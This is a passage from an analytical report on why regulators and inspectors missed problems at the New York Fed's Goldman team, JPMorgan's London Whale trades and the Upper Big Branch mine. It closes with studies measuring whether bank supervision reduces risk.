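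On 15 May Silva and Koh spent about 40 minutes trying to persuade Segarra to change her mind. Silva said the Fed's lawyers had decided Goldman had a policy. He proposed saying instead that it had "basic pieces of a policy" and needed to improve them dramatically. In a passage quoted by PBS, Segarra offered to call it "a very poor policy", but said that professionally she could not agree. She was willing to go through her evidence with anyone and to let her superiors overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Eight days later Silva fired her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her judgement for everyone else's.

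By then both sides thought Goldman's arrangements were inadequate. Segarra was probably right about the guidance, which called for a framework to assess, monitor and report conflicts across the whole bank. Two former examiners who read the code of conduct for ProPublica said it would not qualify. But Silva had a point about her wording, because Goldman could answer a finding of "no policy" by producing a page from its website. He feared he would "lose this entire case" over it.

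It is less clear why he needed her to change the finding herself. If he had let her submit it and then overruled her with written reasons, a later reader could have compared both views on file and judged between them. According to Dudley, a Federal Reserve committee with members from well beyond New York also concluded that Goldman had a policy. The Fed's supervisory letters to Goldman are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether the committee saw Segarra's evidence or how strongly the Fed finally criticised the bank.

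The episode fits Beim's account of how the New York Fed softened its findings better than it fits capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Segarra had no evidence that Goldman played any part in her firing. Silva had also told his team he was disappointed that Goldman balked at helping to rescue Lehman Brothers in 2008, which suggests the bank had not won him over. On the recordings he worries about losing an argument with his own lawyers, as he felt he had over Santander. He may also have wanted to protect Goldman from a loss of confidence, since he told the team that the panic of 2008 had made him vomit and still influenced him. Bank supervisors are supposed to prevent such panics, but that aim can also give them a reason to go easy on a bank, apart from friendship or the hope of a future job.

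### The case against Segarra's account

The New York Fed (2014) "categorically" rejected the allegations about its supervision. It said that it had fired Segarra solely for poor performance, and that senior members of the team had taken her concerns about Goldman seriously and passed them upwards. It added that examiners worked in teams and that its many stages of review were meant to ensure findings were sound. It also noted that she had worked there for less than seven months and had demanded $7 million to settle her complaint.

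Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and pointed to Silva's email as proof that Segarra was "just plain wrong". It also said she had applied unsuccessfully for jobs there three times. Segarra remembered four interviews, and said she had applied to most of the big Wall Street banks. She may have held a grievance against Goldman, but her applications are not evidence of whether its code of conduct met the Fed's guidance.

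The complaints about her manner have some support. She interrupts people on the recordings, including her bosses, and she could be blunt. In February 2012 Kim told her that colleagues thought she had sharp elbows, and advised her to use the word "definitely" only when there was "a consensus view of definitely". But in the same conversation he praised her hard work and her ability to spot problems, and said he had no question about her knowledge or assessments. If her performance was the problem, it seems to have been mainly her manner. Beim had told the New York Fed to put up with abrasive people because they were more likely to speak up.

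Dudley objected that only about ten minutes of the 46 hours of recordings had been released, and said he could not tell whether those minutes were typical of the New York Fed. This objection is fair, and the excerpts are poor evidence of how often such things happened or how Goldman was supervised as a whole. Segarra also chose what to record, and was the only person in the room who knew that others might hear it. But the excerpts are still good evidence of a few particular conversations. A longer recording would not change what Silva asked her to do on 15 May, and the emails from that month largely match the recordings.

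### Why the courts dismissed her lawsuit

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013, asking for her job back and for damages. The next day, the New York Fed's lawyer wrote to the judge that she had "purloined" confidential documents and asked the court to seal them (Gross, 2013). He argued that banks share sensitive information with examiners only because they expect it to stay private.

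Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed the case in April 2014 without deciding whether Segarra was right about Goldman or why the New York Fed had fired her. The law Segarra relied on protects employees of banking agencies who provide information about a possible violation of a "law or regulation". The judge explains in *Segarra v. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (Abrams, 2014) that SR 08-08 is neither, because it tells banks what they "should" do but never what they must do, and the Federal Reserve had not put it through the public consultation that a binding rule requires. She also ruled that refusing to change a finding did not count as providing information. Segarra said that she had also reported violations of more than 15 laws and rules, but her complaint did not claim that the New York Fed had fired her for that.

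The day before the hearing, Judge Abrams disclosed that her husband's law firm was advising Goldman and that he was working on the matter. She offered to consider stepping aside. Segarra's lawyer declined twice, then asked for more details a week after the hearing. Abrams treated the request as an attempt to shop for a different judge.

The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in September 2015. *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015) uses the phrase "frankly quite silly" only for her theory that Silva, Koh and Kim were personally liable because they were indirectly working for another agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), the court rejected her claim against the New York Fed itself.

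The judge's reading of the law seems sound, but it means that this law would not protect an examiner fired for reporting that a bank had ignored guidance such as SR 08-08. Much of an examiner's work is checking whether banks follow such guidance.

### The Senate hearing and the leak

On the day the recordings came out, Senator Warren called for hearings (*Statement from Sen. Warren on New York Fed*, 2014), and a Senate subcommittee held one on 21 November. Dudley, who had spent 21 years at Goldman, told the subcommittee that he had carried out the vast majority of Beim's recommendations. He said that examiners' annual reviews now considered whether they spoke up, and that important decisions went to a committee on which New York had only three of 16 members. He also said that a supervisor was more like a fire warden, who makes sure that a building is safe, than a police officer looking for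 crimes. Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, defended him (American Banker, *Yellen Defends Dudley, Fed Supervision of Large Banks*).

Beim was unconvinced, and said the recordings showed many of the problems in his report "in technicolor" and that people who spoke out at the Fed were still frequently "hammered down". He also doubted that the committee would do much good. Having members from several cities makes it harder for one bank to win over the people who decide, but the committee also adds a layer of review, and his report had blamed such layers for weakening findings. He thought it more important to stop regulators from moving to any bank for three years.

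Robert Hockett, a law professor, had seen no capture while working at the New York Fed, which had even published a mortgage proposal of his that banks hated. But he had not worked in supervision, and friends at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board in Washington had told him stories much like Segarra's. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, questioned whether regulators should have the power to forbid a legal transaction just because they disliked it. That is a strong argument against blocking the Santander deal, but not against documenting an examiner's criticism of a bank's policies.

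The day before the hearing, newspapers had reported that a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman had obtained confidential supervisory information from a former colleague. The New York Fed (2014) said that it had alerted the authorities as soon as it learned of Goldman's suspicions. It had training, signed undertakings and software to prevent such leaks. Only senior staff had to wait a year before working for a bank they had supervised. Both men later pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. Unlike anything on Segarra's recordings, this case showed a bank benefiting directly from its employees' ties to the regulator.

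The Federal Reserve had also just announced two reviews, one by its own staff and one by its Inspector General, of whether officials making decisions about the largest banks received all the information they needed, including dissenting views. Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back to check on progress, and he said only that he would think about it. In 2016 the Inspector General reported that employees' willingness to share their views varied between the regional Reserve Banks, and even between teams at the same one. That willingness depended heavily on how their managers behaved, so reorganising had evidently not been enough.

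### Silicon Valley Bank and the changes since 2025

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 was a harder test of whether the Federal Reserve had learned to act on its examiners' findings. The bank was in California and supervised by the San Francisco Fed, so the case is weak evidence about the New York teams. The bank had grown very quickly on deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

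In April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice-chair for supervision, published *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also bluntly criticized the supervisors. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding on the subject until November 2022. They began work on an enforcement agreement in the summer of 2022 and still had not delivered it when the bank collapsed.

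Barr's review also found that examiners had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. No written policy required this. Staff had learned it from internal discussions and from seeing how their colleagues' work was treated. This pressure could slow examiners even if they had not grown close to the bank. Similarly, NRC staff wanted near-certain proof before closing the Davis-Besse reactor. Barr's finding suggests that the habits Beim described in 2009 had persisted and were not limited to New York.

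Since 2025 the Federal Reserve has moved towards narrower supervision. In June 2025 it stopped treating a bank's reputation as a separate risk for examiners to assess. In November it told examiners, in a published set of principles, to concentrate on material financial risks and not to be distracted by procedures and paperwork that do not threaten a bank's soundness. Michelle Bowman, who had succeeded Barr as vice-chair for supervision, planned to cut the Washington supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

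Bowman argues that examiners had spent too much time on process and too little on the risks that make banks fail. The Silicon Valley Bank case partly supports her, since examiners there issued many findings but were slow to issue one on interest rates. Barr, who stayed on as a governor, has warned against weakening supervision. The case also supports him, because the examiners were already hesitant to press the bank without more proof.

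Both matters on Segarra's recordings would be harder to pursue under the new approach. The Fed's objection to the Santander deal was largely about Goldman's reputation, and a missing conflict-of-interest policy is easy to dismiss as paperwork. An examiner who wanted to raise either would first have to show that it threatened the bank's finances.

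## JPMorgan and Upper Big Branch: how firms controlled what inspectors saw

The New York Fed's examiners at Goldman Sachs mostly had the evidence they needed. In the same months of early 2012, OCC examiners inside JPMorgan Chase were receiving less and less information about a portfolio that went on to lose about $6 billion. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010, managers hid hazards from visiting inspectors, and some went to prison for it. But the inspectors at both JPMorgan and the mine already had enough information to be suspicious.

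### JPMorgan's London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also had a small team in London that traded credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. The team's positions grew so large that other traders nicknamed one of its members, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

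The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the affair in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The face value of the team's contracts rose from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. Losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan. The bank never told them that the portfolio had grown more than tenfold in 2011. It did send them risk reports showing that the office had broken its own stress limits eight times in the first half of that year, sometimes for weeks, but the examiners did not follow up. Late in 2011 they learned that the office had made about $400 million on a bet, and they did not ask what the bet was. A gain that large should have worried them as much as a loss, because the office was supposed to invest spare deposits cautiously.

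At a quarterly meeting in January 2012, the office told the OCC that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled it. That month the trades pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a firm could lose on a bad day. In routine notices, the bank told the OCC about the breach and said that a new model would soon produce a much lower estimate. On 27 January the new model cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach although the traders had not reduced their positions. The examiners did not ask why the figure had fallen or whether anyone had tested the model properly. The bank later found errors in the model's spreadsheets and went back to the old model.

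In February and March, the bank left the office's results out of its standard reports to the OCC and put them in a new management report that the examiners did not receive. The examiners did not notice the omission, and asked for the new report only after newspapers wrote about the London trades on 6 April. The bank answered their questions with what the Subcommittee called "blanket assurances and unhelpful aggregate portfolio data", and at first denied that the traders had overvalued their positions. In July it cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million.

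The bank had resisted its examiners before. In December 2010 the OCC told the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions better. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected that senior management already knew what the office was doing and that it had little need for more limits or controls. The OCC did not check whether the office made the changes.

On another occasion, the bank stopped sending the OCC daily profit-and-loss figures from its investment bank. Douglas Braunstein, the chief financial officer, said someone had leaked data and the bank did not know who. When the reports resumed, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, reportedly raised his voice at Braunstein in front of the examiners and said he had ordered the halt himself because the OCC did not need so much information.

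The Subcommittee concluded that JPMorgan had "dodged" oversight. The bank admitted serious mistakes but said its senior managers never meant to mislead anyone. The false assurance in January and the denials in April are good evidence that somebody at the bank evaded oversight. The missing results are weaker evidence, because the bank could have lost them while reorganising its reports.

Whatever the bank intended, the examiners could have noticed that a monthly figure had stopped arriving. They also had information about the limit breaches, the $400 million gain and the new model. In September 2013 the bank paid about $920 million to American and British regulators, and the British regulator found that the bank had failed to be open and cooperative. No court convicted anyone of misleading the examiners.

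### Upper Big Branch: advance warnings and two sets of books

Upper Big Branch belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. According to the accident report by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal agency that inspects mines, the disaster began when a cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays ignited methane, a gas that seeps out of the rock. The small explosion set off coal dust along the tunnels, killing miners as far as 5,000 feet away. Mines normally prevent this by blowing fresh air through the tunnels and covering the coal dust with crushed rock, which does not burn, but Upper Big Branch was doing too little of both.

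It is a crime to warn a mine that an MSHA inspector is coming. Many coal mines are so big and deep that even a surprise visit leaves time for a warning (KCUR, 2013). Power Magazine reported from an MSHA briefing that security guards at Upper Big Branch radioed the mine office when inspectors arrived, and dispatchers passed the warning underground. Dispatchers testified that managers had threatened them with consequences if they didn't pass it on. Gary May, the mine's superintendent, admitted using code phrases to relay the warning. According to the prosecutors' announcement, *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*, the warnings helped him hide poor airflow, piles of loose coal and a shortage of rock dust.

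Managers also changed the ventilation in areas where inspectors planned to go. An inspector could then measure the airflow accurately and still learn little about the air miners breathed on other days.

The law requires mines to list every hazard in an examination book, which inspectors and miners can read. Upper Big Branch also kept production and maintenance books for managers. MSHA found that staff often wrote hazards in these private books and left them out of the official one. Some of the omitted entries described conditions like those on the day of the explosion, including missing water sprays. At a briefing in June 2011, an MSHA official cited three dates on which the books differed, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA*. Miners testified that managers had pressed them to keep hazards out of the official book, which makes careless record-keeping a less likely explanation. The mine also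 had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported.

Miners could have told MSHA about all this through a free, anonymous hotline. In the roughly four years before the explosion, the hotline received no complaints about conditions underground. Miners said they feared losing their jobs. The subsidiary's president had threatened to fire a whole crew when a foreman stopped work to fix the ventilation.

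### The convictions

Hughie Stover, the head of security, had told guards to give advance warning of inspections, but he told investigators that he would have fired any guard who did. He also had someone throw away thousands of pages of security records after the explosion. A jury convicted him of making false statements and obstruction, and he was sentenced to three years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of West Virginia's *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (2012).

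May pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede MSHA and was sentenced to 21 months in prison. Besides giving warnings, he had ordered someone to falsify an examination book and told miners to rewire a methane detector to keep a machine running. The Rural Blog (2013) reports that another former miner, Thomas Harrah, received ten months for faking the foreman's licence he used to carry out safety examinations. Harrah's case shows that even a complete entry in an official book may have been made by someone unqualified.

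David Hughart received the longest sentence, 42 months. He had run other Massey mines and had no direct role at Upper Big Branch, but he admitted taking part in a corporate conspiracy to warn miners of inspections. Prosecutors said the warnings occurred at several Massey mines from 2000 to March 2010, according to *Ex-Mine Official Sentenced in Blast Case*. They noted in *Goodwin Announces Former Massey Executive Sentenced To 42 Months In Prison* that his sentence was a year above the top of the advisory sentencing range.

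Hughart implicated Don Blankenship, Massey's chief executive, who denied wrongdoing. In 2015 a jury acquitted Blankenship of the felony charges and convicted him of a misdemeanour, conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards. An appeals court upheld the conviction and his one-year sentence, according to Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017).

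Blankenship later challenged his conviction because prosecutors had withheld documents they should have given him, as Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021) describes. The Supreme Court declined to hear his last appeal in 2022. The courts established that the mine's superintendent and security chief had worked to deceive inspectors, but they punished Blankenship, the chief executive, only for the safety violations.

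### What the mine inspectors missed

The inspectors were not lenient. In the 18 months before the explosion, they cited the mine for 684 violations, and MSHA proposed more than $1.3 million in penalties. In fiscal year 2009, the mine received more citations and orders of one serious type than any other mine in the country. According to MSHA's summary of its internal review (2012), the reviewers found the staff dedicated to protecting miners. This evidence fits neither Kwak's loose definition of capture nor Carpenter and Moss's strict one.

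But the reviewers also found that inspectors missed hazards that no telephone warning could have hidden. The mine's plan required two extra rows of roof supports in the tunnel beside the coal face where the explosion began, but the company had installed only one. Inspectors went through that tunnel four times after the district manager approved the requirement and never cited the company for the missing row. Part of the roof later fell, restricting the airflow and letting methane build up.

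Although the company kept a second set of books, the official examination books in the last four months still contained hundreds of entries showing how long hazards had gone uncorrected. Inspectors did not use these books effectively. They also judged rock dust by eye in older parts of the mine, as MSHA's procedures required, although studies had shown this was unreliable. They skipped parts of the mine during each of their six regular inspections, and their supervisors did not notice.

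Inexperience explains much of this. Budget cuts before 2006 had driven out experienced inspectors, and new ones needed about two years of training. The lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had between 13 and 52 months of experience at MSHA. The agency also lost knowledge of this mine through staff turnover. In 2004 its engineers had studied methane bursting through cracks in the floor and had suggested precautions. Two managers who knew about the problem then changed jobs, and nobody had put the engineers' reports in the files that later staff used to review the mine's ventilation.

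MSHA could also have used stronger penalties. It never reviewed eight violations that met its criteria for possibly "flagrant" offences, which carry much larger fines. In six cases, it lacked the staff to investigate whether managers had knowingly broken the law. A computer error kept the mine off a list of possible repeat offenders. If MSHA had formally classed the mine as a repeat offender, inspectors could have ordered miners out of any area where they found another serious violation.

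The internal reviewers found no evidence that MSHA's failings caused the explosion. MSHA published their review with an independent panel's assessment of it. The panel concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and might have prevented it. The panel's conclusion seems more convincing, given the missing roof supports. The company created the hazards, but inspectors had several chances to make it remove them.

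### Six ways to manage an inspector

Across these two cases and the earlier ones, firms controlled six things: when inspectors came, where they went, what they read, who they talked to, what the firm could call confidential, and whether the inspectors' superiors backed them.

Control over timing is most useful for hiding problems that staff can fix quickly and then let slip again, such as poor airflow. At Upper Big Branch, investigators learned of the warnings from miners and dispatchers who testified after the explosion. MSHA responded with "impact inspections", in which inspectors may arrive outside normal hours and take control of the mine's telephones before anyone can call underground. Continuous measurements are harder to prepare for, unless the firm can tamper with the instruments, as May did with the methane detector.

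A company representative who guides a mine inspector learns where the inspector is heading, even if the company has an innocent reason for controlling the route. The law lets a representative accompany the inspector, and an inspector unfamiliar with the mine may well need a guide. Inspecting several places at once can counter the company's advance knowledge. MSHA began such an inspection at Upper Big Branch on 9 March 2010, sending inspectors to check the air in three working areas. If managers took air from one area to improve the airflow in another, an inspector might be in the area that lost air. Investigators learned of the ventilation changes only after the disaster.

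A firm can control what inspectors learn from documents by keeping hazards out of the official book, or by sending totals that hide one portfolio among many. Investigators exposed both practices by comparing internal records with what the inspectors had received. Inspectors could do the same during routine visits if they had a right to see working records as well as official ones. They can also collect their own samples or question outsiders, and questioning outsiders would have exposed Madoff. The OCC needed a simpler check, a list of the reports it expected and someone to follow up when one did not arrive.

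Firms can keep staff quiet by frightening them or, as Madoff did, by choosing who meets the inspector. At Upper Big Branch, investigators discovered the fear by interviewing 269 people, some of whom described threats from managers. A hotline was not enough, even though the law protected miners who used it. Private interviews are better, particularly if inspectors choose whom to interview and speak to enough people that nobody can tell who complained. The lack of complaints should also have made inspectors suspicious. When a mine has hundreds of violations and nobody complains, the miners are probably afraid to complain or expect nothing to come of it.

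Legal privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer, while confidentiality covers a much wider range of business secrets. JPMorgan's worry about leaks was a plausible reason to tighten security but a poor reason to stop sending figures to the OCC, because encryption and a named list of recipients would have dealt with the leaks. The dispute became public only because the Subcommittee questioned the people involved. In 2006, Congress removed one common objection to sharing privileged documents by letting a bank give them to its federal regulator without losing the right to withhold them from others. An inspector can also ask the firm to list everything it has withheld, with reasons, and have someone independent check the claims.

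A firm can also complain to an inspector's superiors, as one oil company did about a new MMS inspector. The Interior Department's reviewers learned of this complaint by asking the inspectors. Firms need some means of appeal, because inspectors make mistakes. Superiors who overrule an inspector should record why, so that others can check whether they were persuaded by a good argument or gave in to pressure.

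Formal appeals can weaken enforcement even when inspectors don't change their minds. Until 2013, MSHA counted a violation towards repeat-offender status only once any appeal was over, so a mine could delay the penalty by contesting citations. On the day May was sentenced, the agency toughened the rule, and it can now count citations as soon as inspectors issue them. According to GBH (2013), the rule could have helped prevent the disaster.

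### Where management becomes obstruction

Most firms choose one person or office to deal with inspectors, usually for good reasons. A single contact can track requests and make sure someone answers each one. Without that contact, three departments may give an inspector three different figures because each defines a loan or an accident differently. The contact can also protect customers' data and keep visitors away from dangerous machinery. Inspectors benefit too, since an inspector new to a bank with hundreds of thousands of employees would otherwise struggle to find the right person.

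Having a company contact becomes a problem when inspectors cannot bypass that person. A contact can help by finding the right engineer and leaving the room, but one who answers for the engineer or sits in on every conversation gives the firm a chance to remove whatever it dislikes. Inspectors should therefore test early whether they can approach an employee directly or take a record from the original system. If the firm objects, they may learn something from its reasons.

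The law prohibits only much more serious conduct. Lying to a federal investigator is a crime, as is destroying records to impede an investigation, and Stover went to prison for both. May's falsification of an examination book was also clearly illegal. According to the MSHA official who described the private production books in 2011, keeping them was not itself illegal, but leaving hazards out of the official book was.

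Some evasion stays within the rules. MSHA had set stricter dust limits in parts of Upper Big Branch where the dust contained a lot of silica, which damages the lungs. The company found that if it replaced a cutting machine, MSHA would give the unit a new designation and restore the looser limit, although the new designation did nothing to protect the miners. MSHA's reviewers said that the operator had taken advantage of the procedure, but they also blamed the district office for allowing it.

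Warning a site that an inspector is coming can also be a crime in one industry and routine in another. A mine manager could go to prison for a phone call announcing an inspector, while MMS told its own inspectors to call oil companies 20 minutes before landing. Banks usually know about an examination weeks ahead. Advance notice does little harm when the evidence is a year of trading records that the bank cannot easily alter, but it does great harm when a crew can cover the evidence, such as a pile of coal dust, in half an hour.

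Omissions are the hardest to punish. Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime, but prosecutors would have to prove corrupt intent, and a missing report could be an oversight. A rule that requires the firm to deliver a specific report by a set date avoids this problem, because missing the deadline is a violation whatever the reason. The rule works only if inspectors notice that the report is missing, and the examiners at JPMorgan took two months to notice.

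## Where the cases broke down, and what larger studies show

Officials in all six cases had some warning, but the warnings failed for different reasons. The table shows what happened in each case at the four steps of access, recognition, reporting and action. "First failure" marks the earliest step, in that order, that went badly wrong.

| Case | Access | Recognition | Reporting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
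| Davis-Besse | Mostly worked | **First failure:** residents did not know what the rust could mean | News of the leak missed the managers who needed it | Headquarters dropped its shutdown order |
| Madoff | **First failure:** staff relied on his papers and did not check them against outside records | Staff accepted contradictory answers | Offices did not share what they knew | The SEC closed its inquiries |
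| Macondo well | **First failure:** no official saw the pressure test | Engineers approved flawed plans | Some staff kept their doubts to themselves | Nobody intervened |
| Goldman Sachs | Mostly worked | Worked | **First failure:** superiors pressed an examiner to change her finding | Unknown, because the Fed's letters are confidential |
| JPMorgan | **First failure:** the bank left key results out of its reports | Examiners did not question the breaches they knew about | Little to report | Began after newspapers wrote about the trades |
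| Upper Big Branch | **First failure:** warnings and private books hid hazards | Inspectors overlooked missing roof supports | Engineers' reports never reached the right file | Many citations, but not the strongest penalties |

More cases failed first at access than at any other step, but the firms were not always to blame. Madoff could not have stopped the SEC from asking the share depository for its records, and no rule required anyone to send the Deepwater Horizon's pressure test results to the government. In all four of these cases something also went wrong at a later step, so access alone might not have been enough.

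All six cases can be explained without capture, at least in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense. Ignorance, inexperience, inattention and narrow rules explain most of what the inspectors missed. Upper Big Branch is the easiest to explain without capture, and even the gifts to MMS inspectors explain little about the blowout.

Capture is a more plausible explanation for two decisions by senior staff. At the NRC, they dropped the shutdown order, and at the New York Fed, they pressed Carmen Segarra over her finding. But fear of losing a legal argument could also explain both decisions.

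This does not mean that capture was absent. It leaves few documents behind, and an investigator who has already found incompetence has less reason to keep looking. (Kotz, who searched hard for corruption at the SEC, is an exception.)

### Why better access may add little

Suppose a firm has 100 serious problems. For each one, an overseer has an 80 percent chance of seeing the evidence and, having seen it, a 50 percent chance of recognising what it means. There is then a 60 percent chance that a clear report reaches the top, and a 50 percent chance that somebody there acts on it. On average, the overseer sees evidence of 80 problems and recognises 40, clear reports of 24 reach the top, and the firm has to fix 12.

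Giving the overseer perfect access, with every key and password in the building, raises the number of problems fixed from 12 to 15. Leaving access unchanged and raising the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it to about 22. Access already worked four times in five, so perfecting it can multiply the result by at most 1.25, whereas the increase in the chance of action multiplies it by 1.8.

Each of these chances is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.6, for example, is the chance of a clear report about a problem that the overseer has already seen and recognised. The four numbers can therefore be multiplied even if the steps influence one another. But the comparison assumes that better access leaves the later chances unchanged, which may be wrong. The 20 problems that the overseer used to miss may be the ones the firm hid best, and so the hardest to recognise. An overseer who moves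 into the building may also come to understand the firm better. If that raised the chance of recognition to 0.7, perfect access would lead to 21 fixes instead of 15. Or the overseer may grow close to the staff and report less, and a fall in the chance of a report from 0.6 to 0.48 would cancel the whole gain from perfect access.

The example also leaves out prevention. A mine may repair a fan because an inspector might come, and that fan never becomes one of the 100 problems. To measure prevention, researchers have to compare firms that get more supervision with firms that get less.

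### The inspections nobody hears about

The six cases are a bad sample for judging whether inspection works. Nearly all are well documented because something went badly wrong and someone investigated. If a resident inspector notices a corroded bolt and the plant replaces it, no inspector general writes a report. The cases can show how oversight fails but not how often, and a reader who knew only these six would probably conclude that inspectors are close to useless.

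Comparing closely watched firms with the rest does not help much in judging the effect of supervision, because regulators send more people to the firms that worry them. As a result, supervision can look like a cause of bank failure in the raw figures.

A newer study, *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), avoids part of the problem by including banks that did not fail. It used confidential records of all examinations of American commercial banks between 2000 and 2023, and found that examiners' ratings strongly predicted which banks would fail within a year. As a bank approached failure, its examinations became more than twice as frequent and more than twice as long. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed had already faced a public enforcement action, compared with 35 percent of the others. Examiners also made banks admit to losses, and the corrections that banks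 made to their accounts after examinations can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

The predictions are a little less impressive than they sound, because supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes, and a closure after a bad rating may partly reflect their own opinion of the bank. The federal deposit insurance fund also lost an average of 23 cents for every dollar of a failed bank's assets, which suggests that supervisors often acted late. Even so, the ordinary bank failure looks quite different from the six cases, because officials generally knew that the bank was in trouble and did something about it.

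### What happens when supervisors leave

Researchers test whether supervision itself makes banks safer by studying events that, for reasons unrelated to a bank's condition, changed how closely officials watched it. One such event involved savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In 1983, the regional office that supervised thrifts in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas. The official reason was that Dallas had better transport links.

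Most of the supervisors refused to go. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. These two were responsible for nearly 500 thrifts, whereas the normal load later in the decade was no more than three per supervisor. Examinations fell by 28 percent, and many of the rest lasted only part of a day. Supervision took at least two years to recover.

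Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the five states with those elsewhere, which had to follow the same rules. The thrifts that had lost their supervisors increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than the others, and by more than seven points by the end of 1985. Their assets also grew 15 to 21 percent more. Accounting devices made their capital look slightly stronger than before, but without those devices it fell by about one percent of assets relative to thrifts elsewhere.

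The evidence that the loss of supervisors caused the extra risk is strong. The Texas oil and property boom is unlikely to explain it, because commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district.

The estimate of how many thrifts failed as a result is rougher. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the odds of failure rose by 30 percent, or about 24 extra failures, which cost the insurance fund around $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive, since it assumes that the link between risky investments and failure among thrifts in other districts also held in these five states.

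In early 1986, other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the thrifts stopped building up extra risk. The borrowed supervisors and examiners knew nothing about these thrifts beforehand, so familiarity was evidently not essential, although Kandrac and Schlusche think it might have helped.

Thrift examiners at the time collected facts but had no power to ask for changes. Supervisors judged those facts and pressed the thrifts to correct problems. The district lost nearly all of its supervisors at once, while its examiners left more gradually. The episode therefore tests recognition and action at least as much as access. It also compares normal supervision with almost none, so it cannot show how much a regulator gains by putting an inspector inside a firm it already visits regularly.

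*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) addresses that question more directly. It traces the opening and closing of the OCC's field offices over three decades, using the agency's old internal telephone directories. The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business and could take over its work, so the closures had little to do with the health of the banks the small office supervised.

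After the OCC closed an office, the affected banks' ratio of capital to assets fell by 3.7 percent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area, according to the three researchers' own summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A bank with a ratio of 8 percent would have dropped to about 7.7. The ratio fell because the banks raised dividends by 10 percent more than other banks did, not because they made larger losses. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. When the OCC opened an office, banks nearby increased their capital. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC did not supervise, did not react to the closures.

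More of the affected banks failed two to three years later, but this result is weaker and was only marginally significant in the most demanding comparison.

Gopalan and colleagues concluded that moving supervisors away from banks to prevent capture can do harm. But they also found that banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted less to losing it, which could be a sign of capture. These banks' supervisors may have grown lenient, so the banks lost little discipline when the office closed. Or years of supervision may have taught the banks good habits that lasted.

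Extra attention from supervisors also seems to help. Each of the 12 Federal Reserve districts supervises the banks based there and spends more hours on its largest few, but a bank that is among the largest in one district might be mid-sized in another. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) compares top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts that did not rank near the top. The top-ranked banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly, which counts against the common complaint that close supervision holds banks back.

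Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that their matching may have missed something. For example, the leading bank in a region may face less competition and so have less need to take risks. They also could not tell which of the supervisors' activities made the difference. All three worked at the New York Fed, and Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Federal Reserve Board, so most of these researchers had a professional interest in finding that supervision works. But Gopalan and colleagues were at a university, and their results also suggest that it works.

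These studies measure the overall effect of supervision, including any harm from capture. Banks grew riskier when supervisors left or moved further away. If supervisors usually became so friendly with banks that they did more harm than good, the banks should have grown safer. This finding is the best evidence against keeping inspectors at a distance as a general policy, though it comes entirely from banking, where researchers have decades of regular accounts.

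### Which inspectors are lenient, and why

Supervision can be worth having on average and still be too lenient. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns examining many state-chartered American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules, and a bank's condition does not determine whose turn it is. This rotation is much like having a second team repeat an inspection, across thousands of banks.

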